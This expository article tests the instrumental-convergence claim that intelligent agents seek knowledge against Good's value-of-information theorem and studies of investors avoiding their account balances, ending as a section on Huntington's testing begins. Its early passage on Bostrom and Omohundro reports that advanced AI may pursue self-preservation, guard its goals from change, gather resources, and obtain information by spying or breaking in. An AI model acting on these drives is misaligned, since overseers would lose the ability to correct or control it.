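# Deliberate information avoidance and the claim that intelligent agents seek knowledge

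## The claim that intelligent agents will seek knowledge, and the reasoning behind it

Information avoidance is the refusal of information that a person knows exists and would refuse even if it were free. Economists and psychologists have documented it among investors who stop looking at their accounts when the stock market falls, people at risk of an inherited disease who decline to be tested for it, and people who prefer not to learn how their choices affect others. Such refusals are hard to reconcile with standard economics, in which information is worth exactly as much as it improves a decision. Since a person can ignore useless information, free information should never be unwelcome.

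Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that knowledge helps with almost any goal, so an intelligent agent will seek knowledge whatever else it cares about. If this is true of intelligent agents in general, then people who turn down free information either reason badly or want things that knowledge does not help them get.

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, sets two conditions for counting a failure to learn something as deliberate avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. A patient who skips an expensive scan may dislike the price, fear the result, or both, and the case counts only if the patient would also skip a free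 one. Skimming past the news to save attention does not count either, because access that takes attention is not free. A person can also avoid information they already know, as when someone who knows their bank account is empty chooses not to log in and look at the balance.

The cleanest evidence comes from people who pay to avoid information. Golman and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Eil and Rao gave people an IQ test or had other participants rate their attractiveness, then showed them part of their results. People whose partial results were worse than expected were less likely to ask for the full results, and some gave up money to avoid them.

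### The instrumental convergence thesis

The best-known AI version of the claim comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. For example, a very capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or computing decimals of pi.

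Bostrom argues that such a machine's behavior would still be partly predictable. His instrumental convergence thesis concerns instrumental values, which are things worth having as a means to something else. It holds that some of these would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, protecting one's present final goals from change, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring more resources. The sand counter and the pi calculator have entirely different goals, but each would get further if it kept running and had more computers.

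Bostrom treats acquiring knowledge as part of improving one's thinking, which he calls cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons well makes better decisions, so it is more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever these are. For similar reasons, he writes, "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information." Bostrom first introduces the thesis as applying to "almost any intelligent agent", but he formally states it only for "many". His claim about information is weaker still, because agents only "tend to" value "many kinds" of it. The popular version, that any intelligent agent wants to know as much as it can, is a much stronger claim.

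The idea predates 2012. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A later summary, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), used the example of a robot whose only aim is to win games of chess against good players. More computing power would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro also counted information as a resource, and expected such systems to get it by trading, spying, breaking in, or using better sensors.

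Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people who file a tax return have no drive to do so. They file because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. Similarly, under the thesis, an agent with no curiosity would still look things up, but would have no reason to once doing so stopped being useful.

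### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom follows the claim about knowledge immediately with a list of cases in which it fails.

Some knowledge and some kinds of rationality are of no use to a given agent. His example is the "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look favorable to an agent with inconsistent probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers often cite it to show that probabilities ought to be consistent. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little from a few inconsistencies and saves the effort of removing them. An agent need not value understanding for its own sake, so there is no general reason to expect it to pursue understanding that doesn't serve its goals.

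An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own and may be indifferent to acquiring more. Knowledge can also take too much time and effort to acquire, or require too much storage and processing afterwards. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

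The remaining exceptions apply even when acquiring knowledge takes no effort or resources. An agent's final goals may involve not knowing certain facts. It may also have incentives to remain ignorant that arise from strategic commitments, signaling or social preferences, which Bostrom explains when he discusses why an agent might change its own goals. Commitment matters because an agent whose mind others can inspect may need to bind itself before they will trust it with a bargain. Signaling is the attempt to influence what others infer about one's dispositions. Social preferences are other people's wishes about what goes on in one's mind, which can include what one knows. For example, a person may leave a friend's diary unread because the friend wants it kept private.

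Bostrom adds that all of these often apply to human beings. At the other extreme, he describes a special situation in which an agent has fairly unbounded final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so to shape the future according to its preferences. He argues that a rational agent in this situation would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement, and he limits the claim to such agents.

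### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

Apart from these exceptions, Bostrom argues from decision theory that intelligent agents will seek knowledge by default. The instrumental value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by making its best choice with the information than by making its best choice without it. In the standard models this value is never negative, and it is zero if the information will never affect the agent's decisions.

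The most often cited proof appears in I. J. Good's three-page note "On the Principle of Total Evidence", published in 1967. Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years before. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given its jockey, and another given its jockey and many other facts. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should a bettor prefer the one based on more evidence? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes several forerunners of Good's proof. Frank Ramsey proved much the same result in a two-page note that he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

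The argument starts with an agent that has several acts to choose from and is unsure which of several hypotheses is true. Its prior is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before learning more. An act's expected utility is its average utility across the hypotheses, weighted by these probabilities. If the agent must choose at once, it takes the act with the highest expected utility, here called act A.

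Now let the agent make a free observation first. Whatever the result, A is still on offer, so the agent can do no worse than to take A again. If some other act looks better in the light of the result, the agent switches. Judged by the updated probabilities, then, the act it chooses after each possible result is at least as good as A. Next, weight each result by its probability and add up. The updated probabilities, averaged over all the results the agent might get, come back to the prior, so the average value of always taking A is exactly what A was worth before the observation. The informed choice matches or beats A under every result and therefore matches or beats it on average. In symbols, with acts Aⱼ, hypotheses Hᵢ, possible results Eₖ and utilities u:

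Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) · u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) · u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the result.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares the possible results of an observation to US states, and the agent's acts to tax regimes. A government that wants to maximize total net income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the uniform one in every state, and since every resident lives in exactly one state, it also does at least as well in total.

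Ahmed and Salow's other illustration is a bet on the horse Red Rum that wins or loses one dollar, with a free tip available beforehand. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the bettor gives Red Rum a 70 percent chance after a favorable forecast and 30 percent after an unfavorable one. Without the tip, the horse's chance is 50 percent and the bet is worth nothing. With the tip, the bettor bets only after a favorable forecast. That happens half the time, and the bet is then worth 40 cents, so listening to the tip is worth 20 cents. If the 30 percent were 60 percent instead, the tip would be worth nothing, because the bettor would bet after either forecast. The theorem concerns only what the agent should expect in advance, so a tip can still mislead and a good outcome is not guaranteed.

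Good compared a free observation with no observation. The statistician David Blackwell had already studied how to compare any two sources of information. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counted one experiment as more informative than another if every level of risk (expected loss) that a decision-maker can attain with the second is also attainable with the first, for every possible risk function. This last condition is the closest thing in the mathematics to Bostrom's "wide range of final goals". The ranking does not depend on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve, so the more informative experiment is at least as useful as the other for both the sand counter and the pi calculator.

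The result has since appeared in the literature on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a version of it and restates it for that field as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalization. When it learns a fact, it adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on that fact.

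### What the proof assumes

The theorem is sometimes taught as a formal version of the platitude "look before you leap", but Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion clearly false. Nobody disputes the algebra, but it is debatable how often the theorem's assumptions hold.

The observation must be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this means it takes no time and forgoes no opportunity, as well as costing no money. Payoffs must depend only on what the agent does and how the world is, so that holding a belief brings neither benefit nor harm in itself. The agent must choose by expected utility and update by conditionalization. Its preferences must also stay the same between deciding whether to observe and acting afterwards. If someone expects to be tempted by what they learn, the step that says the later choice is at least as good as A fails, because their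 later self may rank the options differently.

Two further conditions concern the world around the agent. First, getting the information must not change the facts on which success depends. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists a related requirement, that states be independent of acts, along with consistency over time and well-behaved priors. It notes that extra information can lower expected utility when actions alter the probabilities of states. Second, there must be no observers who would treat the agent differently for having the information. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote, saying that the standard model assumes agents are not transparent to one another and that knowledge has no value as an end in itself. He says such idealizations are often invalid in the real world.

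A subtler assumption is that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow build a counterexample without this assumption, adapting a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock face has a single hand that points to one of 60 positions. A glance is reliable only to within one position either way, so if the hand is at 53, a glance reveals only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Before you look, someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so you should decline both. If you look and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions you cannot rule out are even. The even bet then appears to be worth about 67 cents, so you buy it and lose. If the hand were at an even position, you would buy the odd bet for the same reason and lose. You can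 foresee this, so the sensible course is not to look.

The clock example depends on a contested description of perception. Many people first object that an observer who knew the setup could work out the exact position from the range, since the range 52 to 54 arises only when the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that the observer cannot tell precisely which range a glance has delivered. They claim only to show that a supposed platitude depends on this question, not to settle it. The example does little to explain why people avoid medical tests or bank statements, because a test result or a balance usually arrives in plain figures. Ordinary refusals of information cast the most doubt on a different assumption, that beliefs in themselves do neither good nor harm.

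### When beliefs themselves hurt

Belief-based utility is the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from anything the belief leads one to do. Economists call it anticipatory utility when it comes from expecting good or bad events, as with dread of an illness or pleasure in a coming holiday. These feelings invalidate the central step of the proof, because a person who receives an unwelcome test result can ignore it when choosing what to do but cannot in the same way stop it from affecting how she feels.

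A woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she is ill, and she must choose between a life plan suited to illness and one suited to health. The right plan yields 10 units of utility and the wrong one yields 0. Without a test, she has an even chance of choosing correctly, so her expected utility is 5. A free and perfectly accurate test would let her choose correctly every time, raising it to 10. The test is therefore worth 5 units, and she would take it unless her feelings about knowing the result outweighed that gain.

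The example can also include distress, equal to k times the square of the probability she gives to being ill, where k measures how strongly she feels. If she stays ignorant, that probability is 0.5 and her distress is 0.25k. If she takes the test, she is equally likely to become certain that she is ill, with distress of k, or certain that she is well, with no distress. Her expected distress is then 0.5k, which is 0.25k more than if she stays ignorant.

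| | Expected yield of the plan | Expected distress | Total at k = 12 | Total at k = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 | 0.25k | 2 | −1 |
| Test | 10 | 0.5k | 4 | −2 |

At k = 12 the test leaves her 2 units better off, so she takes it despite the extra worry. At k = 24 it leaves her 1 unit worse off, so she declines. She is indifferent at k = 20. When she declines, she is still reasoning correctly, because she maximizes expected utility and would update correctly on whatever she learned. She differs from the agent in Good's proof only in what she cares about.

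Not every dislike of bad news could produce such a refusal. Suppose distress is k times the probability of illness, without the square. Untested, she feels 0.5k. Tested, she has an even chance of k and an even chance of zero, which also averages 0.5k. The possible increase in distress is exactly offset by the possible relief, so however large k is, she should take the test for the 5 units it is worth. This follows from the fact used in Good's proof that updated probabilities average out to the prior. If feelings are linear in probability, no test can change their expected value.

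She would therefore refuse the test only if her distress were a curved function of the probability. If distress is proportional to the square of the probability, going from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.75k and going from 0.5 to 0 removes only 0.25k, so at even odds the test raises her expected distress. Curvature in the other direction has the opposite effect. If distress is proportional to the square root of the probability, it rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Her distress is then about 0.71k without the test and 0.5k on average after it, so she would want the test even if it could not change her plans.

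Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) proved in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* that, in general, adding a term that is linear in probabilities to a person's utility never changes which sources of information that person prefers. The person avoids information if utility is a concave function of the belief, curving downward as it does with the squared distress, and seeks information if the function is convex. An awkward consequence is that two people with opposite views of what counts as good news can make identical choices. Wanting to hear that one is well does not, by itself, affect the decision to be tested.

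Blackwell's ranking helps to explain why information can improve a person's decisions but make her feel worse. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative experiment spreads a person's later beliefs more widely around the same average. This spread never lowers the expected value of her decision, because the value of the best available act is a convex function of her beliefs. But if her distress grows with the square of the probability of illness, the spread always raises her expected distress. Which effect is larger can depend on how accurate the test is. If the woman with k = 24 takes a rougher test that is right three times out of four, she will afterwards put her probability of illness at either 0.75 or 0.25. Her plan will fit 75 percent of the time, a gain of 2.5, and her expected distress will rise by 0.0625k, or 1.5. She comes out 1 unit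 ahead, so she would accept this test even though she would refuse the exact one.

A concave relationship between beliefs and feelings is not enough for a whole theory of information avoidance, partly because it predicts too much avoidance. Golman and colleagues point out that concavity alone implies that people should avoid any information without practical use, but people plainly seek some of it. They cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which participants were willing to pay for information about the state of the world even though the same choice was best in every state.

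The other problem is that squared distress treats high and low priors alike. A perfect test taken at prior p adds k × p(1 − p) to expected distress, which is 0.09k whether the person has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of illness. Real patients seem to behave differently. Golman and colleagues report that avoidance is more common among people who already expect the worst, and that women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are stable or fading. Eliaz and Spiegler showed that no utility function over beliefs, squared or otherwise, can describe a patient who prefers the more accurate test when almost sure of being well and the less accurate one when almost sure of being ill, so long as the patient updates correctly and maximizes expected utility. They saw three ways to fix this: give up expected utility, let feelings depend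 on the prior as well as the new belief, or give up correct updating. They favored the last, which would make information avoidance part of a larger habit of managing one's own beliefs.

### Hedonic and strategic reasons

Golman and colleagues classify the reasons for avoiding information using the example of an investor who hears on the evening news that the market has fallen. He decides whether to log in and check his own portfolio, and then he may trade. Looking can affect his welfare through how he feels when he sees the figures and through what he does afterward, so the reasons for not looking fall into the same two groups.

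Hedonic reasons concern how the information would make the person feel. Usually the person wants to avoid the unpleasantness of bad news, as the woman with k = 24 does. A person with strategic reasons expects that the information would change somebody's behavior for the worse, and stays ignorant to prevent it. Sometimes only the person's own behavior is at stake. For example, a speaker about to give an important address may decide not to watch a recording of an earlier talk, for fear that it would destroy her confidence. In other cases the concern is someone else's behavior. A union leader may choose not to ask the members whether they would accept management's first offer, because not knowing how little they would settle for puts the leader in a stronger position to bargain for them.

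The division helps show which of Bostrom's exceptions bear on the refusals that psychologists study. The exceptions for knowledge that takes too many resources to acquire and for agents with a reliable adviser do not, because an agent that declines information for those reasons has no objection to the information itself and would have no motive to refuse it if acquiring it took no resources. A final goal that involves ignorance resembles a hedonic reason, since a person who suffers from a belief cares about the belief for its own sake. Commitments, signaling and social preferences are mostly strategic reasons, which an agent without feelings could share with a person.

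In practice the two kinds of reason are often hard to separate. An investor who does not log in after a bad day on the market avoids both an unpleasant sight and the temptation to sell in a panic, and his login record will look the same whichever reason he had.

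## Investors who stop checking their accounts

Online investment accounts record when customers look at their money. Logging in is free and takes a few seconds, so an investor who stays away after bad news is declining information that is easy to get. Economists call this the ostrich effect, the tendency to check one's finances less when bad news is likely.

The term "ostrich effect" comes from a study of interest rates. *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields* (Galai and Sade, 2006) compared Israeli government Treasury bills with bank deposits that were just as risky but harder to turn into cash. The Treasury bills paid more, even though savers normally demand a higher return for giving up easy access to their money. The gap was wider in periods of greater uncertainty. Galai and Sade ruled out taxes, risk and transaction costs as the cause. They suggested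 that easily traded assets come with a steady flow of market information, and that some savers accepted a lower return to avoid it.

Yields are only indirect evidence of what people choose to look at. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, counted how often investors logged in to their accounts. They also widened the term "ostrich effect" to cover any avoidance of information that a person fears will be distressing.

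### The 2009 model

In Karlsson and colleagues' model, an investor hears at date 1 how the stock market has done, whether she wants to or not, and uses this to estimate her own gain or loss, p. Her actual result is p + d, where d depends on her particular holdings and is zero on average. She can look up d for free at date 1 or wait until date 2, when she will learn it automatically.

The investor's feelings depend on how her wealth compares with a reference point, the level she is used to. The function u gives the pleasure of being above that level or the pain of being below it, with u(0) = 0. Looking at her account affects her feelings in three ways.

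One is that definite knowledge has more emotional impact than a suspicion. If she looks, whatever she feels at date 1 is multiplied by 1 + α. Looking also resets her reference point faster. An investor who has seen her balance gets used to it at once and feels nothing further about it at date 2. If she has not looked, her reference point moves only part of the way, and a fraction θ of the estimated gain or loss is left for her to feel later. Her two options are therefore:

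Look now: (1 + α) · u(p + d) at date 1, then u(0) = 0 at date 2

Wait: u(p) at date 1, then u(θp + d) at date 2

Suppose first that her feelings are proportional to gains and losses, so that u(x) = x and d averages out. Let α be 0.5 and θ be 0.2, and let the market news suggest a gain or loss of 10.

| | Felt at date 1 | Felt at date 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10, looks now | −15 | 0 | −15 |
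| Loss of 10, waits | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Gain of 10, looks now | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Gain of 10, waits | 10 | 2 | 12 |

She looks at her account after good news and waits after bad news. In general, looking is better than waiting by (α − θ)p, so she behaves this way whenever α is larger than θ. If θ were larger, she would do the opposite, because it would be worth feeling the full impact of bad news at once to avoid a lingering disappointment.

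In this example, the same belief hurts the investor more if she has looked, so even a linear u can make her stay away. This is consistent with Eliaz and Spiegler's proof that feelings linear in probability never change which information a person wants, because their proof applies when feelings depend only on what the person believes.

The third effect of looking concerns risk. She must face the uncertainty about d either now or later, and people generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Suppose the market is flat, d is equally likely to be 5 or −5, and she feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If she waits, the uncertainty feels like a loss of 2.5 on average. Looking now multiplies that by 1.5, to 3.75, so she waits. After a gain of 10, a disappointing d would still leave her 5 ahead, so looking is safer.

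Knowing their balance can also help investors trade, so Karlsson and colleagues add the expected value of any trades that looking makes possible. This value is never negative, so it can only be a reason to look. Investors who cared only about trading should look about as often after falls as after rises, and most often after large moves. Staying away after falls in particular suggests that something else discourages investors from looking.

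The investor in the model correctly interprets everything she learns, so she is not deceiving herself. Whether she will be an ostrich depends on α, θ and the shape of u, so the model alone does not predict it. Karlsson and colleagues did not measure these separately, but inferred from the login data that the impact of looking must be large and the lag in the reference point small.

### Logins in Sweden and the United States

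Karlsson and colleagues analyzed two sets of daily totals. One covered January 2002 to October 2004 and came from the Swedish Premium Pension Authority, which lets citizens choose how to invest part of their state pension. On an average day, 10,903 people logged in, and there were 1,142 changes to investments. The researchers subtracted the changes from the logins and found that when the return, measured against the average index level of the previous four days, was one percentage point higher, there were 120 to 140 more logins a day.

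The other data set came from Vanguard, an American investment company with about 21 million investors, and covered January 2006 to June 2008. An extra percentage point was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, compared with a daily average of about 417,000. The American result was statistically strong in both models, while the Swedish one was weak in one model and strong in the other.

The Swedish data count against the possibility that people log in because they want to buy, and that their buying pushes the market up. The correlation between logins and the stock index was 0.35 with the number of trades held constant, while the correlation between trades and the index was only 0.04 with logins held constant. Alternatively, newspapers may write more about rising markets and so prompt people to look. Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence for this but could not test it.

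Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, could test this and also follow individual investors, because Vanguard gave them daily records for 1,168,309 retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008. They focused on a random sample of 100,000 whose owners received no paper statements, because these people would mainly see their balances by logging in. The typical owner was in their mid-forties and held mostly stocks. The median account had logins on 36 days over the two years and trades on one.

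Logins were 9.5 percent lower the day after the Dow Jones index fell than on other days. Declines over the preceding week and month also reduced logins. Each additional front-page story about the stock market in *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* was associated with about 4 percent more logins. The ostrich effect remained after the researchers controlled for this coverage, so a lack of news in falling markets does not explain it.

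People also logged in less when investors expected bigger swings in the stock market. A 10-point rise in the VIX, an index of those expectations, for example from 20 to 30, went with a 4 percent drop in logins. This is hard to explain if people log in mainly to trade, since a volatile market gives them more reason to watch.

The pattern did not hold after the largest falls. Investors logged in less after a small decline than after a flat day, but logins rose again once the previous day's loss exceeded roughly 3 percent. Such days were rare, and most of them came during the financial crisis in late 2008. Even investors who otherwise avoided their accounts after losses looked more often after these falls.

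### Ostriches as individuals

Sicherman and colleagues also estimated each investor's response separately. Of the 100,000 investors, about 54 percent logged in less after the market fell, 43 percent logged in more, and the rest never logged in. Most of these estimates were too imprecise to mean much, but 13,862 were statistically significant. Of those, 10,962 (79 percent) were for ostriches, who logged in less after a fall, and 2,900 (21 percent) were for investors who logged in more. Chance alone would produce over 2,000 significant results in each direction, so the 2,900 are not many more than one would expect if nobody really behaved that way, while the 10,962 are far more than chance can explain.

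Investors who checked their accounts less after market falls in 2007 tended to do the same in 2008. The correlation between investors' responses in the two years was 0.39, or 0.46 among those whose responses were statistically significant in both. Sicherman and colleagues call this a stable personal trait, though correlations of this size still allow for considerable change in individual behavior. The effect was stronger among men, older investors and people with larger balances.

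The researchers then studied 66,468 accounts from the full sample that had never held stocks. Among the 1,707 owners with a significant response, the proportions were reversed, and 67 percent logged in more after the stock market fell. Bond prices often rise when stocks fall, so a bad day for stocks may have been good news for these people. They may also have enjoyed comparing themselves with neighbors who had bought stocks. Either way, they logged in more when looking was pleasant, which a general habit of ignoring falling markets would not explain.

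Weekends provide a more direct test of whether people check their accounts for pleasure. Markets are closed, so someone who logs in on Saturday and again on Sunday sees the same prices twice and learns nothing new. Over 92 weekends, more people did this when the market had risen the previous Friday or over the previous week, so that a second look could let them enjoy the good news again.

### The pleasure of looking

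If people revisit good news they already know, some of those who stay away after bad news may already know that news too. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the wish to avoid learning bad news from the wish to avoid dwelling on bad news one already knows. They use "attention utility" to mean the pleasure or pain of attending to something, whether or not one learns anything from it.

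Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used records from about 97,400 accounts at Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, from April 2012 to March 2016. The median account held only three stocks. Earlier researchers had related logins to the performance of the whole market, but an investor can know how the market has done and still be unsure about her own stocks. These records showed what each investor held. The team followed investors for five trading days after a purchase, using only periods in which the person made no further trades.

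Investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the stock they had just bought had risen the day before, against a baseline of about 45 percent. The difference shrank to 1.5 points after controlling for the size of the change, the market, the investor's other stocks and personal characteristics. The researchers argue that investors must already have known how the stock was doing, because people who logged in to find out would have been equally likely to do so after a rise or a fall.

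That argument is incomplete, because an investor might have heard that the stock was up without knowing by how much, and logged in to find out. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues acknowledge this, and two other parts of their study address it better. Among people who had already logged in once while the market was closed, those whose new stock had risen on the last trading day were about 1 percentage point, or 5 percent, more likely to log in again the next day. The researchers excluded cases where the investor traded as soon as the market reopened, so these people were probably not preparing an order.

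The other part was three online experiments. In the first, British investors named the most valuable stock they had held for at least six months. The researchers emailed each of them a description and graph of the stock's performance over that time, both on its own and relative to the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They also offered £1 for completing a survey about the stock. Taking the survey meant thinking about the investment again, but it would reveal nothing more about how the stock had performed.

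Among the 1,753 people in the analysis, 25.7 percent of those whose stock had lost value took the survey. The rate was 5.1 percentage points higher among those whose stock had gained. The difference was 5.9 points between people whose stock had beaten the index and those whose stock had not.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered some people, chosen at random, £2 instead of £1. Doubling the payment raised participation by 2.9 percentage points, while having a stock that had gained raised it by 4.6. The effect of the payment was only marginally significant, so the comparison is rough.

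The third experiment, with 3,945 American investors, tested whether people wanted the information itself. Half received the same kind of email as before. The others received a graph without the percentages and a promise of exact figures if they took the survey. The promise had no detectable effect on participation. People whose stock had beaten the S&P 500 index were 7.4 percentage points more likely to take part, but whether the stock had gained or lost value had no significant effect.

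The experiments could not randomly assign people to own a winning stock, and people who picked winners may differ in other ways from people who picked losers. The information offered in the third experiment was also worth little, because anyone can look up a stock price in seconds. In all three experiments, more than 60 percent declined the survey even when their stock had done well, so most refusals had nothing to do with avoiding bad news. Still, the second weekend login and the results of the first experiment are hard to explain by a wish to learn something.

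A person who knows that a stock has fallen and prefers not to look at it already has the knowledge and wants to think about something else. Her behavior therefore does not count against the claim that intelligent agents seek knowledge. An unknown share of the avoidance in the Vanguard data may be of this kind, since people who have heard that the market fell can often guess roughly what their accounts would show.

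### The meerkat study

*The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014) examined records from 2004 to 2009 for 617 British clients of Barclays Wealth Management. These investors logged in more often both when the market rose and when it fell. The researchers had expected them to act like ostriches and avoid their accounts when the market fell, but ended up comparing them to meerkats, which stick their heads up to look around whenever something happens.

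In Gherzi and colleagues' main model, logins were about 6 percent higher than on a flat day when the market rose 1 percent, and about 2 percent higher when it fell 1 percent. When they excluded days on which the investor traded, the increase after a 1 percent fall shrank to less than half a percent. Over five-day periods, with the same exclusion, investors logged in slightly less when the market had been falling. Gherzi and colleagues suggest that the exclusion itself may explain this, because a larger share of logins led to trades in falling markets and so were not counted. More people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday after a bad Friday, which supported the meerkat pattern.

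The data also included investors' answers to a short questionnaire on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious. More neurotic investors increased their logins more sharply when the market fell. So anxiety about money does not always make people avoid their accounts, and may make some check more.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. For their main result, Sicherman and colleagues compare days after a fall with days after a rise, while Gherzi and colleagues compare both with a flat market. Investors in the Gherzi study looked at their accounts more after a 1 percent fall than on a flat day, but still less than after a 1 percent rise. Duane Seppi, who co-wrote both ostrich papers, suggested to Gherzi and colleagues that any large move might make people want to look, while an aversion to bad news holds some of them back when the move is downward. Sicherman and colleagues' finding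 that logins recovered after severe falls fits this explanation.

The investors also differed greatly in how often they checked their accounts. The meerkats logged in on 37 percent of trading days, while Gherzi and colleagues estimate the daily rate at about 2 percent for the Vanguard customers and 0.2 percent for the Swedes. Frequent traders have more use for current prices than people saving for a distant retirement, and in the 2009 model this makes them more likely to check after prices fall. They may also prefer to get bad news over with. Gherzi and colleagues describe a 2009 laboratory experiment by Brown and Kagel that is consistent with the practical motive. Participants held one of twenty stocks and could check how the others had done. Most checked when their own stock was falling, which is when they might want to switch, and only a minority checked when it was rising.

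Later data from Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues make it harder to attribute the whole difference to active trading. Their customers also managed their own stocks through a Barclays company, and logged in on 20 percent of days on average. They logged in more when the FTSE 100 had risen, and less the further it had fallen, which replicates the ostrich effect in a much larger British sample. But the study covered only the days after a purchase, left out the most extreme returns, and didn't include a financial crisis. The meerkat study included 2008. It also compared logins with the market's move on the same day, while Sicherman and colleagues used the day before. An investor who follows a crash as it happens may behave differently the next morning.

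### Whether staying away does harm

Small investors often sell after prices drop and fail to buy back before prices recover. Someone who does not log in cannot easily make this mistake, so Sicherman and colleagues suggest that the ostrich effect might protect people from selling in a panic.

Their trading data are consistent with this. After the market fell, fewer people logged in, but those who did were roughly an eighth more likely to trade, so the total number of people trading hardly changed. Ostriches also traded less than other investors in falling markets. But people who had already decided to trade would have logged in anyway, so the data do not show that the absent investors would have sold if they had looked. The researchers did not know what anyone bought or sold, and they did not compare ostriches' returns with those of other investors. They point out that staying away helps if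 prices soon bounce back, as they tend to after a bad day or week, and can hurt in a longer decline.

Avoiding an account can also interfere with unrelated decisions. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that investors were about 10 percent more likely to trade their other stocks on days after a recently bought stock had risen than on days after it had fallen. The difference nearly disappeared once they controlled for whether the investor had logged in. Investors who did not want to see one losing stock seem to have avoided the whole account, and so neither bought nor sold anything else. Trading less does not necessarily hurt them, because many small investors trade too much.

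The harm is clearer with everyday bank accounts. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite research by Olafsson and Pagel, who used data from a financial app in Iceland and found that people avoided checking their accounts when they were deep in debt or short of cash. These people could have saved substantial penalty fees by checking more often.

Some investors deliberately avoid checking their accounts to protect themselves. The investment writer Rick Ferri and his wife did not open their fund statements for about three years because his emotions and bad judgment had hurt them in the past. This is consistent with Good's proof that free information never lowers expected utility, because the proof assumes that a person's preferences stay the same after learning something, and Ferri expected his to change.

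### Delay and refusal

In the 2009 model, everyone learns everything by date 2, so the investor chooses only when to find out. It is debatable whether a delay of a few days counts as refusing knowledge. By Golman and colleagues' definition, someone who declines a free look at her account today is avoiding information today. But if she looks on Friday instead of Tuesday, she loses only the chance to use the information in between.

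For most of the Vanguard customers, this information had almost no practical use. They were saving for retirement, and the median account had one day of trading in two years, so seeing the balance a few days earlier would almost never have changed what they did. Even a slight reluctance to see bad news would be enough to make them wait. Their logins show that feelings can outweigh information that has very little practical value, but they are weak evidence of what people would do if the information were more useful.

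A longer absence would be harder to explain this way. Karlsson and colleagues point out that an investor who stays away through a long decline keeps comparing her wealth with a reference point that is too high, and so keeps feeling the loss. They call this "death by a thousand cuts". A patient person would do better to look and get used to the new figure, while someone who cares mostly about how she feels today might keep putting it off. Only 2.7 percent of the Vanguard customers never logged in during the two years, and some of those may simply have had no interest in their accounts.

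## People at risk of Huntington's disease who decline the test

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that gradually impairs movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and people typically live for another 15 to 20 years, needing more and more care. Doctors can treat some symptoms, but no approved treatment slows the disease.

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease decline to be tested for it. A blood test introduced in 1993 tells people whether they will develop the disease, often decades in advance. The result can affect when they have children, how much they save and when they stop working, so it has far more practical value than an early look at a retirement account.

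### Inheritance and the test

Everyone has two copies of the huntingtin gene, one from each parent. In part of the gene, the DNA letters CAG repeat. Too many repeats in either copy cause the disease, and the test counts them. A parent with one expanded copy passes on either that copy or the normal one, so each child has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the expanded one.

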